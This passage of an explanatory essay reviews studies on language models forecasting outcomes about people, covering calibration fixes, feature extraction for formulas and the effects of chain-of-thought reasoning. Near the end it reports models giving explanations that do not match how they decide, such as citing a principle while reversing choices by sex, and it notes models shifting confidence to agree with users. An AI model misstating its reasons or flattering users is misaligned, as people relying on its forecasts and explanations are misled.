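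Small errors can build up over a long simulation. If the true chance of readmission is 2 percent a month and the model simulates 4 percent, its estimate for a year will be about 39 percent when the true figure is 22. Simulating 10,000 futures instead of 100 would reduce the random variation around 39 percent but would not correct the error. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), which presents a model of this type, therefore recommends treating the model's uncorrected scores as a ranking.

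### Police stops that lawyers had judged

Training a model on recorded answers can produce much better probability estimates. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, used 41,332 accounts of street stops from police officers in a large American city. Attorneys for plaintiffs suing the city had judged whether each account gave legally sufficient grounds for the stop. Abrams and Choi fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 80 percent of the stops and kept 10 percent for the final test.

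The fine-tuned model agreed with the attorneys on 90 percent of the test stops, with an AUC of 0.94. On the half of the stops where it was most confident, it agreed on 98.7 percent. GPT-5.2, a newer model with detailed instructions but no fine-tuning, agreed on 81.5 percent, barely more than the 80.3 percent it would have reached by calling every stop legal. It was also overconfident when it gave very high or very low probabilities.

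This is what the arithmetic of training would predict. Fine-tuning of this sort normally scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. Like the Brier score, this rewards a model for matching the true rate, whereas a reward for right answers alone would push its probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent. (OpenAI does not publish exactly how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1.)

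Abrams and Choi call the model well calibrated partly because its accuracy falls steadily as they include less confident cases. But an overconfident model would show the same pattern if it were right 80 percent of the time when it stated a probability of 99 percent, and 60 percent of the time when it stated 90 percent. Their plot of accuracy against stated probability is better evidence, and it shows that the fine-tuned model's accuracy roughly matches the probabilities it states.

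The model, however, was predicting a lawyer's opinion, which was based on the same few sentences the model was given. Later events couldn't change that opinion, whereas a lost job or a new friend can affect whether a man is arrested again. The opinions also came from one side of the case, the plaintiffs' attorneys. The city's attorney judged 1,311 of the stops and agreed with them on 87 percent. A stated 90 percent means that the plaintiffs' attorneys would approve about nine in ten such stops. That is useful for auditing the police, but it doesn't suggest that fine-tuning would make forecasts of behaviour equally accurate.

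### Correcting the numbers

A model with a good ranking and a bad scale needs a conversion table more than it needs retraining. The most common method, Platt scaling, has four steps:

1. Collect the model's estimates for people whose outcomes are known.
2. Convert each estimate *p* to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. Find the two numbers *a* and *b* for which *a* × (log odds) + *b*, converted back to a probability, best fits the outcomes.
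4. Keep *a* and *b* fixed, and apply them to new people.

The number *b* moves everyone's risk up or down. If *a* is below 1, it pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the patients stays the same and so does the AUC. In the relapse example, *a* is about 1 and *b* is about −1.3, which changes estimates of 30, 70 and 90 percent to 10, 39 and 71 percent.

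*DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports results for a language model that predicts diabetes within a year. The model's average estimate was 21.3 percent, but only 6.0 percent of patients developed the disease. The fitted values were 1.0049 for *a* and −1.5693 for *b*. Because *a* is almost exactly 1, the correction divides everyone's odds by about 4.8, which lowers an estimate of 50 percent to 17 percent. Nearly all of the error came from overestimating how common diabetes is, the same pattern Ren and colleagues found.

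Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the estimate rises. It sorts people by estimate, gives each person a starting value of 1 or 0 based on their outcome, and averages neighbours wherever the values go down. Suppose six people in order of estimate have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 1 in second place is followed by two zeros, so the method averages those three values, and the corrected risks are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1.

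The method can follow any shape, but six people are too few to justify a risk of 100 percent. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of cancer survival models, the method failed in four of five test rounds, probably because it overfit in this way, while Platt scaling helped. Pooling also creates ties, which lowered the health-record model's AUC for dementia.

Platt scaling needs few cases. Lee and colleagues used between 50 and 200 local patients, and the expected calibration error (ECE) for deaths fell from 0.286 to 0.007. But a correction fitted to a small sample is uncertain. If 20 of 100 patients die, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 percent. The correction is also specific to one model, prompt and population. When Kuo and colleagues changed the prompt, ChatGPT's best cutoff moved from 0.86 to 0.74, so a correction fitted to one version would be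 wrong for the other.

Both methods of correcting the estimates need a record of what happened to earlier people, so the last step is actuarial, as it is when an agency looks up the violation rate among earlier prisoners for whom the model gave similar answers. Even a cruder fix, shifting all the estimates until their average matches a published rate, relies on a record that someone else collected.

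### One person with one percentage

A woman who asks a chatbot whether her brother will stay sober has no record of how its past estimates turned out. If it puts his chance of relapse at 70 percent, she can't tell whether men given that estimate relapse 70 percent of the time or 40 percent. She can't assume the estimate is too high, since the models in Ren and colleagues' study overestimated probabilities on some tasks and underestimated them on others. Asking the chatbot how good it is at such predictions won't help much, because Ren and colleagues found those self-ratings comparatively unreliable.

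Models are generally no more reliable when they express probabilities in words instead of numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models explain a known likelihood in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and two Qwen models scored 0.78 and 0.70, but most of the others were miscalibrated. It also helps to leave one's own guess out of the question, because models tend to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

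A published relapse rate would help her more than a second opinion from the chatbot. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The prompt included other agents' recorded results, and the models' typical calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Predicting an agent's success is different from predicting a brother's relapse, but the result suggests that a few real rates can help a lot.

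She can also use the chatbot only to compare her brother with a typical man leaving the same treatment, and take the typical man's probability from the published rate. Suppose the chatbot gives 60 percent for the typical man and 70 percent for her brother. Her brother's odds are about 1.6 times the typical man's. If the published rate is 40 percent, multiplying those odds by 1.6 gives a probability of about 51 percent. This is Platt scaling with *a* assumed to be 1, and it works only if the chatbot's error multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as it nearly did for diabetes.

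She will learn very little about the chatbot's accuracy from whether her one brother relapses. A relapse is only 1.75 times as likely if the true risk is 70 percent as it is if the risk is 40 percent. She would need to know the outcomes for about 20 men with the same estimate to distinguish between those two risks with reasonable confidence.

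## Models that extract facts for a formula to combine

In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn published a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert pathologists examined each patient's biopsy, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of the disease. According to Dawes, the overall ratings were virtually uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. The coded features did predict survival once a regression combined them, so the pathologists had noticed features that mattered but had not reflected them in their overall ratings.

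The regression had a slight advantage in this comparison because it used the survival times to set its weights, while the doctors rated severity, which is not quite the same as survival time. All 193 patients died, so the study can't show whether the ratings separated fatal cases from survivable ones.

Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He gave chess as another example, since a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at. In Sawyer's grid, Einhorn's regression counts as clinical collection with mechanical combination. A language model could do the pathologists' part by reading a file and filling in a form, and a formula could then make the forecast. In the parole study, by contrast, GPT-5 read the transcripts and estimated the risk itself.

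### Five steps from a file to a forecast

1. Define the features. Someone lists the facts to look for and defines each one before seeing any outcomes. "Good housing" is too vague, but two readers can usually agree on whether "a named person has offered him a room". The form also needs a way to distinguish "no" from "not mentioned".
2. Code the files. The model answers the same questions about every file, with the same prompt and settings.
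3. Check the coding. People code a sample of the files without seeing the model's answers, and someone compares the two.
4. Fit a formula. A regression or another statistical method learns from past outcomes how much weight each feature should have.
5. Test the formula on people who played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose this produces the following invented formula for parole violations, in which each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

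log odds = −0.4 − 0.6 × (has a place to live) − 0.5 × (has a job offer) + 0.9 × (fought in the past year)

The burglar's sister has offered him a room, but he has no job offer, and his fight was three years ago. The formula gives him log odds of −1.0, or a risk of 27 percent. Anyone can see which answers on the form produced that risk and how much changing one of them would change it.

The fourth step needs enough past cases. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 people per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. In his example, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students. A formula using each student's test score, college grades and college's selectivity had a correlation of .38 with those ratings when its weights came from a regression and .48 when the weights were equal. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19, though that comparison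 covered only 23 students. An agency with 100 past files and ten features should therefore probably just count points, as Burgess did.

### Remorse on a ten-point scale

In *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to code 1,659 hearings from Nevada and Kentucky. The model received everything the candidate had said and rated it from 1 to 10 for remorse, asking for forgiveness, evasive language, distancing from the crime and self-serving regret, such as complaining about years lost in prison. The researchers generally used a separate prompt for each feature to focus the model on one at a time. For remorse, GPT-4.1 first summarized the candidate's statements and then based its rating on that summary.

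To check the coding, five research assistants read 40 hearings, half of which GPT-4.1 had rated high for remorse and half low. Their majority verdict matched the model's in 39. Chance alone would produce agreement in about half, so kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is

(0.975 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.95

For evasive language, they agreed on 34 of 38 hearings, with a kappa of 0.79. This is strong agreement, but the assistants only had to judge whether evasiveness was high or low. The regression used the full ten-point scale, and this check can't show whether a 6 should have been a 7.

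Büschken and colleagues then used the ratings to explain which candidates the boards released. Adding the five ratings to a model that already included the candidates' recorded characteristics and basic facts about the hearing raised a measure of fit similar to R² from 0.16 to 0.20. In the fullest version of the model, the chance of parole was about four percentage points higher for each extra point for remorse and about two percentage points lower for each extra point for evasion. Asking for forgiveness was not associated with a higher chance of parole.

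These weights describe what parole boards reward. They don't show whether remorseful men are arrested less often, and the researchers report no test on new hearings. But someone with the arrest records could fit the same 1,659 sets of ratings to rearrest, and the weight for remorse might fall to zero. Correcting the weight given to remorse is harder when a model gives a single risk estimate, because nobody knows how much remorse contributed to it. The model may also have learned to favor remorseful people from text about parole boards that do.

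### One overall score or ten separate ones

Two case studies in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* help separate what a model gains by reading text from what it loses by combining the facts itself. The first comes close to directly comparing the two methods, although its files were scientific papers rather than records about people.

GPT-4o mini read the titles and abstracts of 1,248 papers from five journals, two at a time. In one query it picked the paper it predicted would get more citations. In another it picked the better paper on each of ten qualities, including writing quality, impact of results and how catchy the title was. Each paper got one overall score and ten quality scores, based on how often it won. Random forests then predicted citations after three years from four basic facts, such as the number of authors, plus the overall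 score, the quality scores or both.

In all five journals, the ten quality scores helped the formula more than the model's overall score did. Yet the overall score correlated with citations at .34 to .51, and in every journal its correlation was higher than that of any of the nine qualities the researchers list. This resembles Einhorn's result, except that the overall judgment was useful here. Random noise in the overall score is unlikely to explain why the ten scores helped more, since each score already combined more than 300 comparisons.

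The second case study, on reoffending, had no text to extract facts from, and the model's scores added nothing to the recorded facts. It covered 1,003 defendants arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C. When the researchers first asked GPT-4o mini about the defendants one by one, it predicted that none would reoffend. When asked to compare pairs, it relied mainly on earlier arrests and convictions. These did not predict rearrest in this group, though relying on them is sensible in general. A formula fitted to these defendants' outcomes could account for that, but the model had only its general knowledge, which was wrong in this case.

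### Homeless clients and their caseworkers' notes

In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) studied 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. The task was to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on four levels from the street to permanent supportive housing. The clients' records included four yes-or-no facts taken from caseworkers' notes: whether there had been any activity on a housing application, whether the client had refused services, whether they had important documents, and whether they received benefits. The paper does not specify whether people or a model extracted these facts.

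A random forest fitted to these records predicted the right level for 61 percent of clients. Two Llama models, which were not trained on outcomes, received the same records as text and had to give one overall answer. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) contains a prompt of this kind, which tells the model to weigh the structured data against the "nuances" of the notes but doesn't specify the weights.

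| | Records only | Records and a summary of the notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller Llama, no training** | 33% | 47% |
| **Larger Llama, no training** | 23% | 31% |
| **Larger Llama, trained on outcomes** | 70% | 69% |
| **Random forest** | 61% | – |

The summaries helped the untrained models, but the models were still less accurate than the forest. Lee and colleagues then told the smaller model which fact had been most useful to the forest, the best housing a client had reached before 2019. Its accuracy on the records alone rose from 33 to 62 percent. That fact was already in the records, so the model had mainly lacked information about how much it mattered. However, the model's errors now tended to be larger than before.

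Training on outcomes made the larger Llama the most accurate model, and the summaries then added no accuracy. Its lead of nine percentage points over the forest is uncertain, because the test set was 15 percent of the clients, or about 70 people, so the lead amounts to about six people. A model that learns its weights from outcomes can also reproduce past discrimination if it relies on earlier housing, which Lee and colleagues point out is related to race and gender because access to housing has been unequal.

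### What an essay at 11 reveals about a 23-year-old

Extraction can only recover information that is in the text. Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, used essays from a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1958. At 11, the children wrote about the life they imagined at 25. At 23, they completed a symptom questionnaire, and 6.9 percent of the 7,226 people in the analysis scored high enough to suggest depression.

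Four language models, the largest with 32 billion weights, rated each essay from 1 to 5 for optimism, positive feelings, sense of purpose and social ties. A regression converted the average of each model's four ratings into a risk. The AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. A regression that used six childhood facts and no essays had an AUC of 0.74. Adding any one model's ratings to the six facts raised this by at most 0.005, too little to distinguish from no change.

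The averaging may have made the predictions less accurate, because it prevented the regression from giving purpose more weight than optimism. But seven smaller text models that Kua and colleagues trained directly on the outcomes also fell short, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.67. Their scores mostly repeated information in the six facts, and what remained after the researchers removed that information had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

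Two of the six facts were teachers' ratings of each child for problems such as withdrawal and hostility. These ratings are human impressions, so the winning formula combined clinical observations mechanically, much as Einhorn's did. The teachers also knew the child from school, while the models had only one essay to work from.

The same essays may be more useful for predicting other outcomes. Kua and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wolfram that used them to predict educational attainment, cognitive ability at 11 and behaviour at 16. A child's vocabulary and spelling are plausibly better clues to schooling than to mood 12 years later.

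### Facts that never reach the formula

The burglar's form has a line for whether he has a place to live but none for who else lives on the street. Even if the model reads in the file that his old accomplices live there, it may record only "yes" for housing. The formula then cannot account for facts like Professor Glotz's broken leg any better than an actuarial table can, even when the model that filled in the form has read them.

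One remedy is to add a question such as "Does the file mention anything that would make the usual forecast plainly wrong?" The formula can then learn from past cases how often a yes was justified. But coding errors damage rare facts the most. Suppose a fact raises the risk of a violation from 20 to 40 percent, and the model codes it wrongly for one man in ten, whether or not he has it.

| | Half the men have the fact | One man in 20 has it |
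|---|---|---|
| **Violation rate if coded yes** | 38% | 26% |
| **Violation rate if coded no** | 22% | 20% |
| **Apparent effect** | 16 points | 6 points |

The real effect is 20 points in both columns. When the fact is rare, it doesn't apply to about two thirds of the men coded yes, so the fitted formula gives the answer little weight.

A model's consistent errors do less harm than errors that depend on who is speaking, because a regression can compensate only for the consistent ones. GPT-4.1 avoided the lowest and highest ratings even when the prompt told it to use the whole scale, but a regression can correct for this by giving each point more weight. Büschken and colleagues found that coherent speech went with a better chance of parole, and they caution that GPT-4.1's ratings of coherence may partly reflect education, class, race and gender. A formula that used these ratings would carry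 any such influence into the forecast under the neutral-sounding label "coherence".

A single coding error can also matter a lot to one person. If the model misses the date of the burglar's fight and codes it as recent, his estimated risk rises from 27 to about 48 percent. But he can find the mistake by comparing the form with the guard's note, which has the right date. If a model had estimated 48 percent directly, without filling in a form, he would have a hard time showing what went wrong.

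The coding is also relatively easy to recheck when a provider changes the model. An agency can run the new version on a few dozen files that people have already coded. Rechecking a model's overall risk estimates would take hundreds of files with known outcomes.

However, a list of features that people can inspect also tells them what to say. Büschken and colleagues discuss the possibility that remorse is "cheap talk", easy for a candidate to express and hard to verify. If a formula gave points for remorse, lawyers would coach their clients to express it, and the rating would gradually stop distinguishing between candidates. It is harder to fake a room when someone has telephoned the sister to confirm it.

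### Adding the overall judgment to the formula

An agency can use both the form and the model's own forecast. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) used a large database of structured interviews and found that a formula combining ratings on separate dimensions was more accurate than an overall human judgment, and that using both was more accurate than either. Likewise, in the study of scientific papers, using the overall score and the ten qualities together gave the largest gains.

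For a forecast about a person, the hybrid looks like this:

log odds = (weighted sum of the coded facts) + *c* × (log odds of the model's own forecast)

Past outcomes determine *c* along with the other weights. If *c* is close to zero, the model's forecast adds little to the coded facts and the agency can drop it. If *c* is clearly positive, the forecast contains information that the rest of the formula misses, perhaps an unlisted fact or a combination of facts. A *c* below 1 also makes the model's extreme probabilities less extreme, as Platt scaling does.

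The hybrid doesn't always help. It failed with the overall scores for the Washington defendants, and it helped only slightly in the precision paper's third case study, which covered 19,053 algebra students. Adding GPT-4o mini's predictions of exam results to the students' earlier test scores improved precision only as much as having 3 percent more students would have. With so many students, a formula fitted to the data can capture most of the information in the model's predictions. The overall forecast should be most useful to an agency that has few past outcomes and long, informative files.

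If a model was trained on a person's outcome, its score for that person will look too accurate and *c* will be too large. Kua and colleagues avoided this with cross-validation, as in the New York parole study. A model not trained on outcomes doesn't need this precaution, unless someone chose its prompt by trying several on the same people.

Even a useful hybrid may respond too little to a broken leg. Suppose *c* is 0.3, and on an ordinary Friday both the hybrid and the language model give Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema. This Friday the model reads that he has broken his leg and lowers its forecast to 1 percent. The hybrid's forecast falls only to 54 percent, because the hybrid learned from ordinary Fridays to give the model's forecast limited weight.

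A separate column for exceptions could have a much larger weight, provided the past files include enough exceptions. If one person in 100 is a true exception, an agency with 2,000 past files would have about 20 to learn from. That is probably enough to tell whether the model's warnings are nearly always right or right only half the time, but too few to work out which kinds of warning to trust.

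## Whether reasoning aloud makes judgments more like a formula

A language model that writes out its reasoning about a prisoner can look a lot like a points table. It lists the certificate, the sister and the fight, gives each a weight and ends with a number. Whether the number behaves like a formula's is another matter, and researchers can check it with three measures:

- **Variation between runs.** A formula gives the same answer to the same file every time.
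- **Additive fit.** A weighted sum of the recorded cues reproduces an additive formula's forecasts exactly.
- **Response to irrelevant cues.** A formula ignores anything it has no column for, such as a liking for chocolate.

Accuracy is a fourth question, because a model that gave everyone a risk of 30 percent would do perfectly on all three and still be useless.

Reasoning that only made a model noisier from run to run would also make it look less additive. If this noise makes up a fifth of the variation in a model's single answers, a weighted sum can explain at most 80 percent of that variation, even if the model's average answers are perfectly additive. Averaging several runs per file before fitting the formula largely avoids this problem.

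### Students who analysed their reasons

Spelling out reasons can make people's judgments worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's.

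The second result is the weaker of the two for the students who gave reasons. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Thinking Too Much*, their course ratings didn't differ significantly from the control group's, although they were less likely to register for the best courses. The "experts" in that study were students who had already taken the courses.

Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. Analysing reasons can focus people's attention on poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make judgments more moderate, so people distinguish less between the options, much as in the dilution effect. The group that evaluated attributes worked much like Burgess's clerk, but nobody had selected the attributes for them or told them how to add up the results.

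It is uncertain how far this applies to forecasts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that someone could see the changed attitudes as better informed, and their case for harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. That assumption is plausible for choosing jam but less so for predicting parole outcomes, where experts' unaided forecasts were often poor.

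### Grammars, licence plates and apartments

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where verbal thinking makes people perform worse. On three of them, reasoning clearly made the models perform worse too.

In one task, the models saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. GPT-4o was right 87.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 percent when it reasoned first; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The abstract reports a larger drop of 36 points, but that figure compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, a different OpenAI model whose built-in reasoning the researchers could not switch off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. In another task, all six models tested were worse at recognising faces after reasoning.

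The last of the three tasks tests how models handle exceptions. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature gave the right label for 80 percent of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle uniquely. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in an average of 2.9 passes through the list. With reasoning, it needed 12.5 and often failed to finish within the limit of 15. Its accuracy stayed at about 80 percent, which is what the general rule achieves. Reasoning made GPT-4o behave more like a formula that ignores the broken leg. Telling it firmly to match licence plates removed the disadvantage. However, these exceptions were arbitrary, whereas a model can explain why a broken leg keeps a man at home.

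In most cases, reasoning helped the models choose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate every statement from −5 to 5 and counted the apartment with the highest average as correct, so the correct answer was by definition the one an additive formula would give. The table shows how many percentage points a chain of thought added to the share of correct choices. There were 100 sets of four apartments for each size of the best apartment's lead over the next-best. When the lead was large, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of correct choices rose from 81 to 95 percent.

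| | Small lead | Medium lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2 | −1 | +7 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | +12 | +10 | +14 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | +15 | +1 | +12 |

A fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, did much worse with reasoning because it often failed to return an answer. In the reasoning chains that Liu and colleagues read, the models added up the importance of the features. This is the nearest thing to evidence on how well a weighted sum fits the models' judgments. No study seems to have fitted a weighted sum to one model's forecasts about people both with and without reasoning.

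The models in this study are old, and Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected reasoning to cause problems. Later work on models trained to reason at length has found similar problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer deliberation went with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, which involve working out what someone believes or intends. Capping the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, which suggests that length caused some of them, though difficult questions may also prompt longer reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant but made them worse at some physics questions, where their first answer was sometimes correct.

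### Irrelevant shops in arithmetic problems

A chain of thought could help a model ignore irrelevant facts, or give it more chances to use them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, using arithmetic problems in which they controlled exactly what was irrelevant.

Each problem starts as a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The researchers set the path that leads to the answer, add quantities that the answer doesn't depend on, turn everything into sentences and shuffle them. One problem asks how many meat markets a campus has. Three of its statements lead to the answer, and the other two, about another campus's supermarkets and the number of seafood shops, are distractors. A program then checks every step of the model's solution.

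Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43 percent of the time with one distractor and 19 percent with 15. GPT-4.1 fell from 26 percent to 2 percent. One wrong equation fails the whole solution on this measure, and the accuracy of the models' final answers fell less.

Distractors did more damage in longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to

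*m*^δ

where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok, δ rose from about 0.11 with two steps to 0.49 with five. The second value does not fit the accuracy figures. It implies that 15 distractors produce 3.8 times as many errors as one, which is impossible when the error rate starts at 57 percent. The actual rate rose to 81 percent, or 1.4 times as many.

Training on problems with distractors helped, at least for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model and the only one trained. The table shows the percentage of solutions with every step right. Only the last column covers problems longer than those in training.

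| Distractors in training | Test with distractors | Test without distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 36 | 82 | 13 |
| **Few** | 65 | 67 | 7 |
| **Moderate number** | 66 | 69 | 7 |
| **Many** | 78 | 82 | 19 |

Training with many distractors worked best on every test and did not reduce accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few made the model worse on clean problems and on longer ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to score unfinished solutions, so that a search could keep the most promising ones. This raised the best result on longer problems from 19 to 24 percent.

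All the models had to write out their steps, so the benchmark shows that distractors can cause errors in written reasoning, but not whether they would affect direct answers more or less.

Arithmetic is also only a partial stand-in for judging people. The number of seafood shops has no bearing on the number of meat markets, but a prisoner's new hobby might have a slight bearing on his risk. One wrong step makes a sum wrong, whereas giving a little weight to a hobby may move a forecast by only a point. The training is also hard to copy, because somebody has to know which facts in a prisoner's file the model should ignore. The closest parallel is with false exceptions, since the extra shops look just like the shops that matter, much as a supportive sister looks like a reason to lower a man's risk.

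The audit of padded psychiatric profiles is more direct evidence about judgments of people, and it gives little reason to think that reasoning aloud makes those judgments more like a formula. Scores were furthest from the baseline under the prompt that required formal reasoning and a contribution from every feature.

### The same model with and without reasoning

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress from recorded interviews with 1,437 people. They compared the estimates with each person's score on a symptom questionnaire. Some models answered both with and without an instruction to think step by step. Two others, which always reason, ran at low and high reasoning effort.

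| | Correlation with questionnaire | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B, step by step** | .426 → .412 | 10.95 → 11.59 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B, step by step** | .426 → .429 | 13.80 → 11.35 |
| **GPT-4o mini, step by step** | .331 → .311 | 13.66 → 14.15 |
| **o3-mini, low to high effort** | .388 → .422 | 9.56 → 8.23 |
| **GPT-5, low to high effort** | .438 → .451 | 8.18 → 7.72 |

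According to the abstract, more reasoning effort improves accuracy, but only o3-mini's gains were statistically significant, and GPT-5's were small. Reasoning changed the size of the scores more than the ranking of the patients, and the size can be changed with less computation. Adjusting the smaller Llama model's scores to a more realistic distribution, with no reasoning, cut its error from 10.95 to 8.25.

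Rankings improved more in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which predicted how 500 members of a German survey panel had answered questions on topics such as their work, homes and attitudes. Of the three models, only Gemma 4 was strictly the same model with and without reasoning. The researchers tested it in ten conditions, combining five amounts of information about each person with two formats. Reasoning raised the correlation between predicted and real answers in nine of the ten, by up to 0.09. Accuracy, measured by how close each predicted answer was to the real one, changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points and fell more often than it rose.

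Reasoning can't supply information that the text lacks. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' ratings of five personality traits, made with and without a chain of thought, with people's own scores. The highest correlation was .25, for conscientiousness, and it came without a chain of thought.

Reasoning aloud often makes models less accurate on medical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) covered 95 models and 87 tasks, and 86.3 percent of the models did worse with a chain of thought, though the most capable ones lost little. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence about a patient piece by piece and decided when to commit to a diagnosis. Switching reasoning on lowered accuracy in six of the seven models and raised it from 10.9 to 11.3 percent in the other, Qwen3-8B.

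Committing too soon may be part of the problem. With reasoning on, so many cases ended in an early diagnosis that only 3 to 51 per model reached a later checkpoint. Two other comparisons, both using Qwen models, point the same way:

- *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that reasoning made the models slightly more accurate and more confident on medical exam questions, but less willing to decline to answer.
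- In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), the task was to check patients against the entry criteria for clinical trials. Reasoning had no clear overall effect on any of three datasets. On one it added 19 correct answers in total but lost six correct verdicts that the information was insufficient. On another it added one and lost five.

These effects are small, but they fit the earlier finding on hospital deaths, where gpt-oss-120b put almost all the probability on one answer after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems more likely to worsen calibration than to improve it. None of these studies tested whether reasoning improves the calibration of stated risks of arrest or relapse.

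Reasoning aloud may also make a model less consistent. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) asked each of its questions about medical images three times at the same temperature. Reasoning lowered consistency by 8.8 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84 percent in Seed1.5-VL. A drop is expected, because a model that reasons draws hundreds of random tokens before its answer instead of a few. Reasoning therefore seems to make a model less like a formula on consistency, the first of the three measures, although two models and a set of image questions are weak evidence.

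### Changing a fact that the model cites

Some prompts call for reasoning that looks very much like a formula. In one from *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), the model must give each risk factor a low, medium or high weight before predicting whether a person will be arrested again within three years. The example is an 18-year-old with six arrests, no diploma and no job that year.

A list of this kind does not show that the model used the weights to reach its answer. No step multiplies a weight such as "high" by anything or adds up the results. The model generates the answer from all the text in its context, which includes the original file as well as the list, so it can respond to the six arrests directly, whatever weight it wrote beside them. It could also have favoured "yes" from the start and written weights to match. When a model instead fills in a form for a regression, the regression's result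 depends only on what is in the form.

GPT-5 gave unreliable justifications for its parole forecasts, and Claude stated rules that it did not follow in Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests. Both are signs of a gap between a model's explanations and how it makes its judgments. Li, Xu and Li (2025) looked for this gap across nine models and 15 datasets in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*. They compared the factors each model ranked as important with the factors that drove its predictions, and found frequent mismatches, even in models that predicted accurately.

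Explanations are still worth something. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them about people, such as patients with possible heart disease. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. Other models saw the first answer and predicted the second, with and without the first explanation. The measure of usefulness was

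(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, and more reasoning effort brought limited improvement. But in about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

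In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Each model answered each case only once, so some reversals could be random variation between runs, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. When models predicted income, their misleading explanations had more to do with education and occupation than with sex or race, so models may mostly have trouble describing how they use ordinary, important facts.

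The same approach works on a single forecast:

1. Run the original file several times and average the forecasts.
2. Change one fact that the model cites, keep the rest of the file consistent with it, and let the model reason afresh the same number of times.
3. Do the same with a fact that the model does not cite.
4. Compare the changes in the average with the weights in the model's list.

The burglar's file might give these invented results:

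| Fact changed | Weight in the model's list | Change in average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight in prison** | High | 9 points |
| **Welding certificate** | High | 1 point |
| **Sister's offer of a room** | Low | 8 points |
| **Month of birth** | Not listed | 0 points |

If single forecasts typically vary by six points and each version runs ten times, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The fight and the sister clearly matter here. The certificate has no detectable effect, despite its "high" rating, and the model's rating of the sister's importance was too low.

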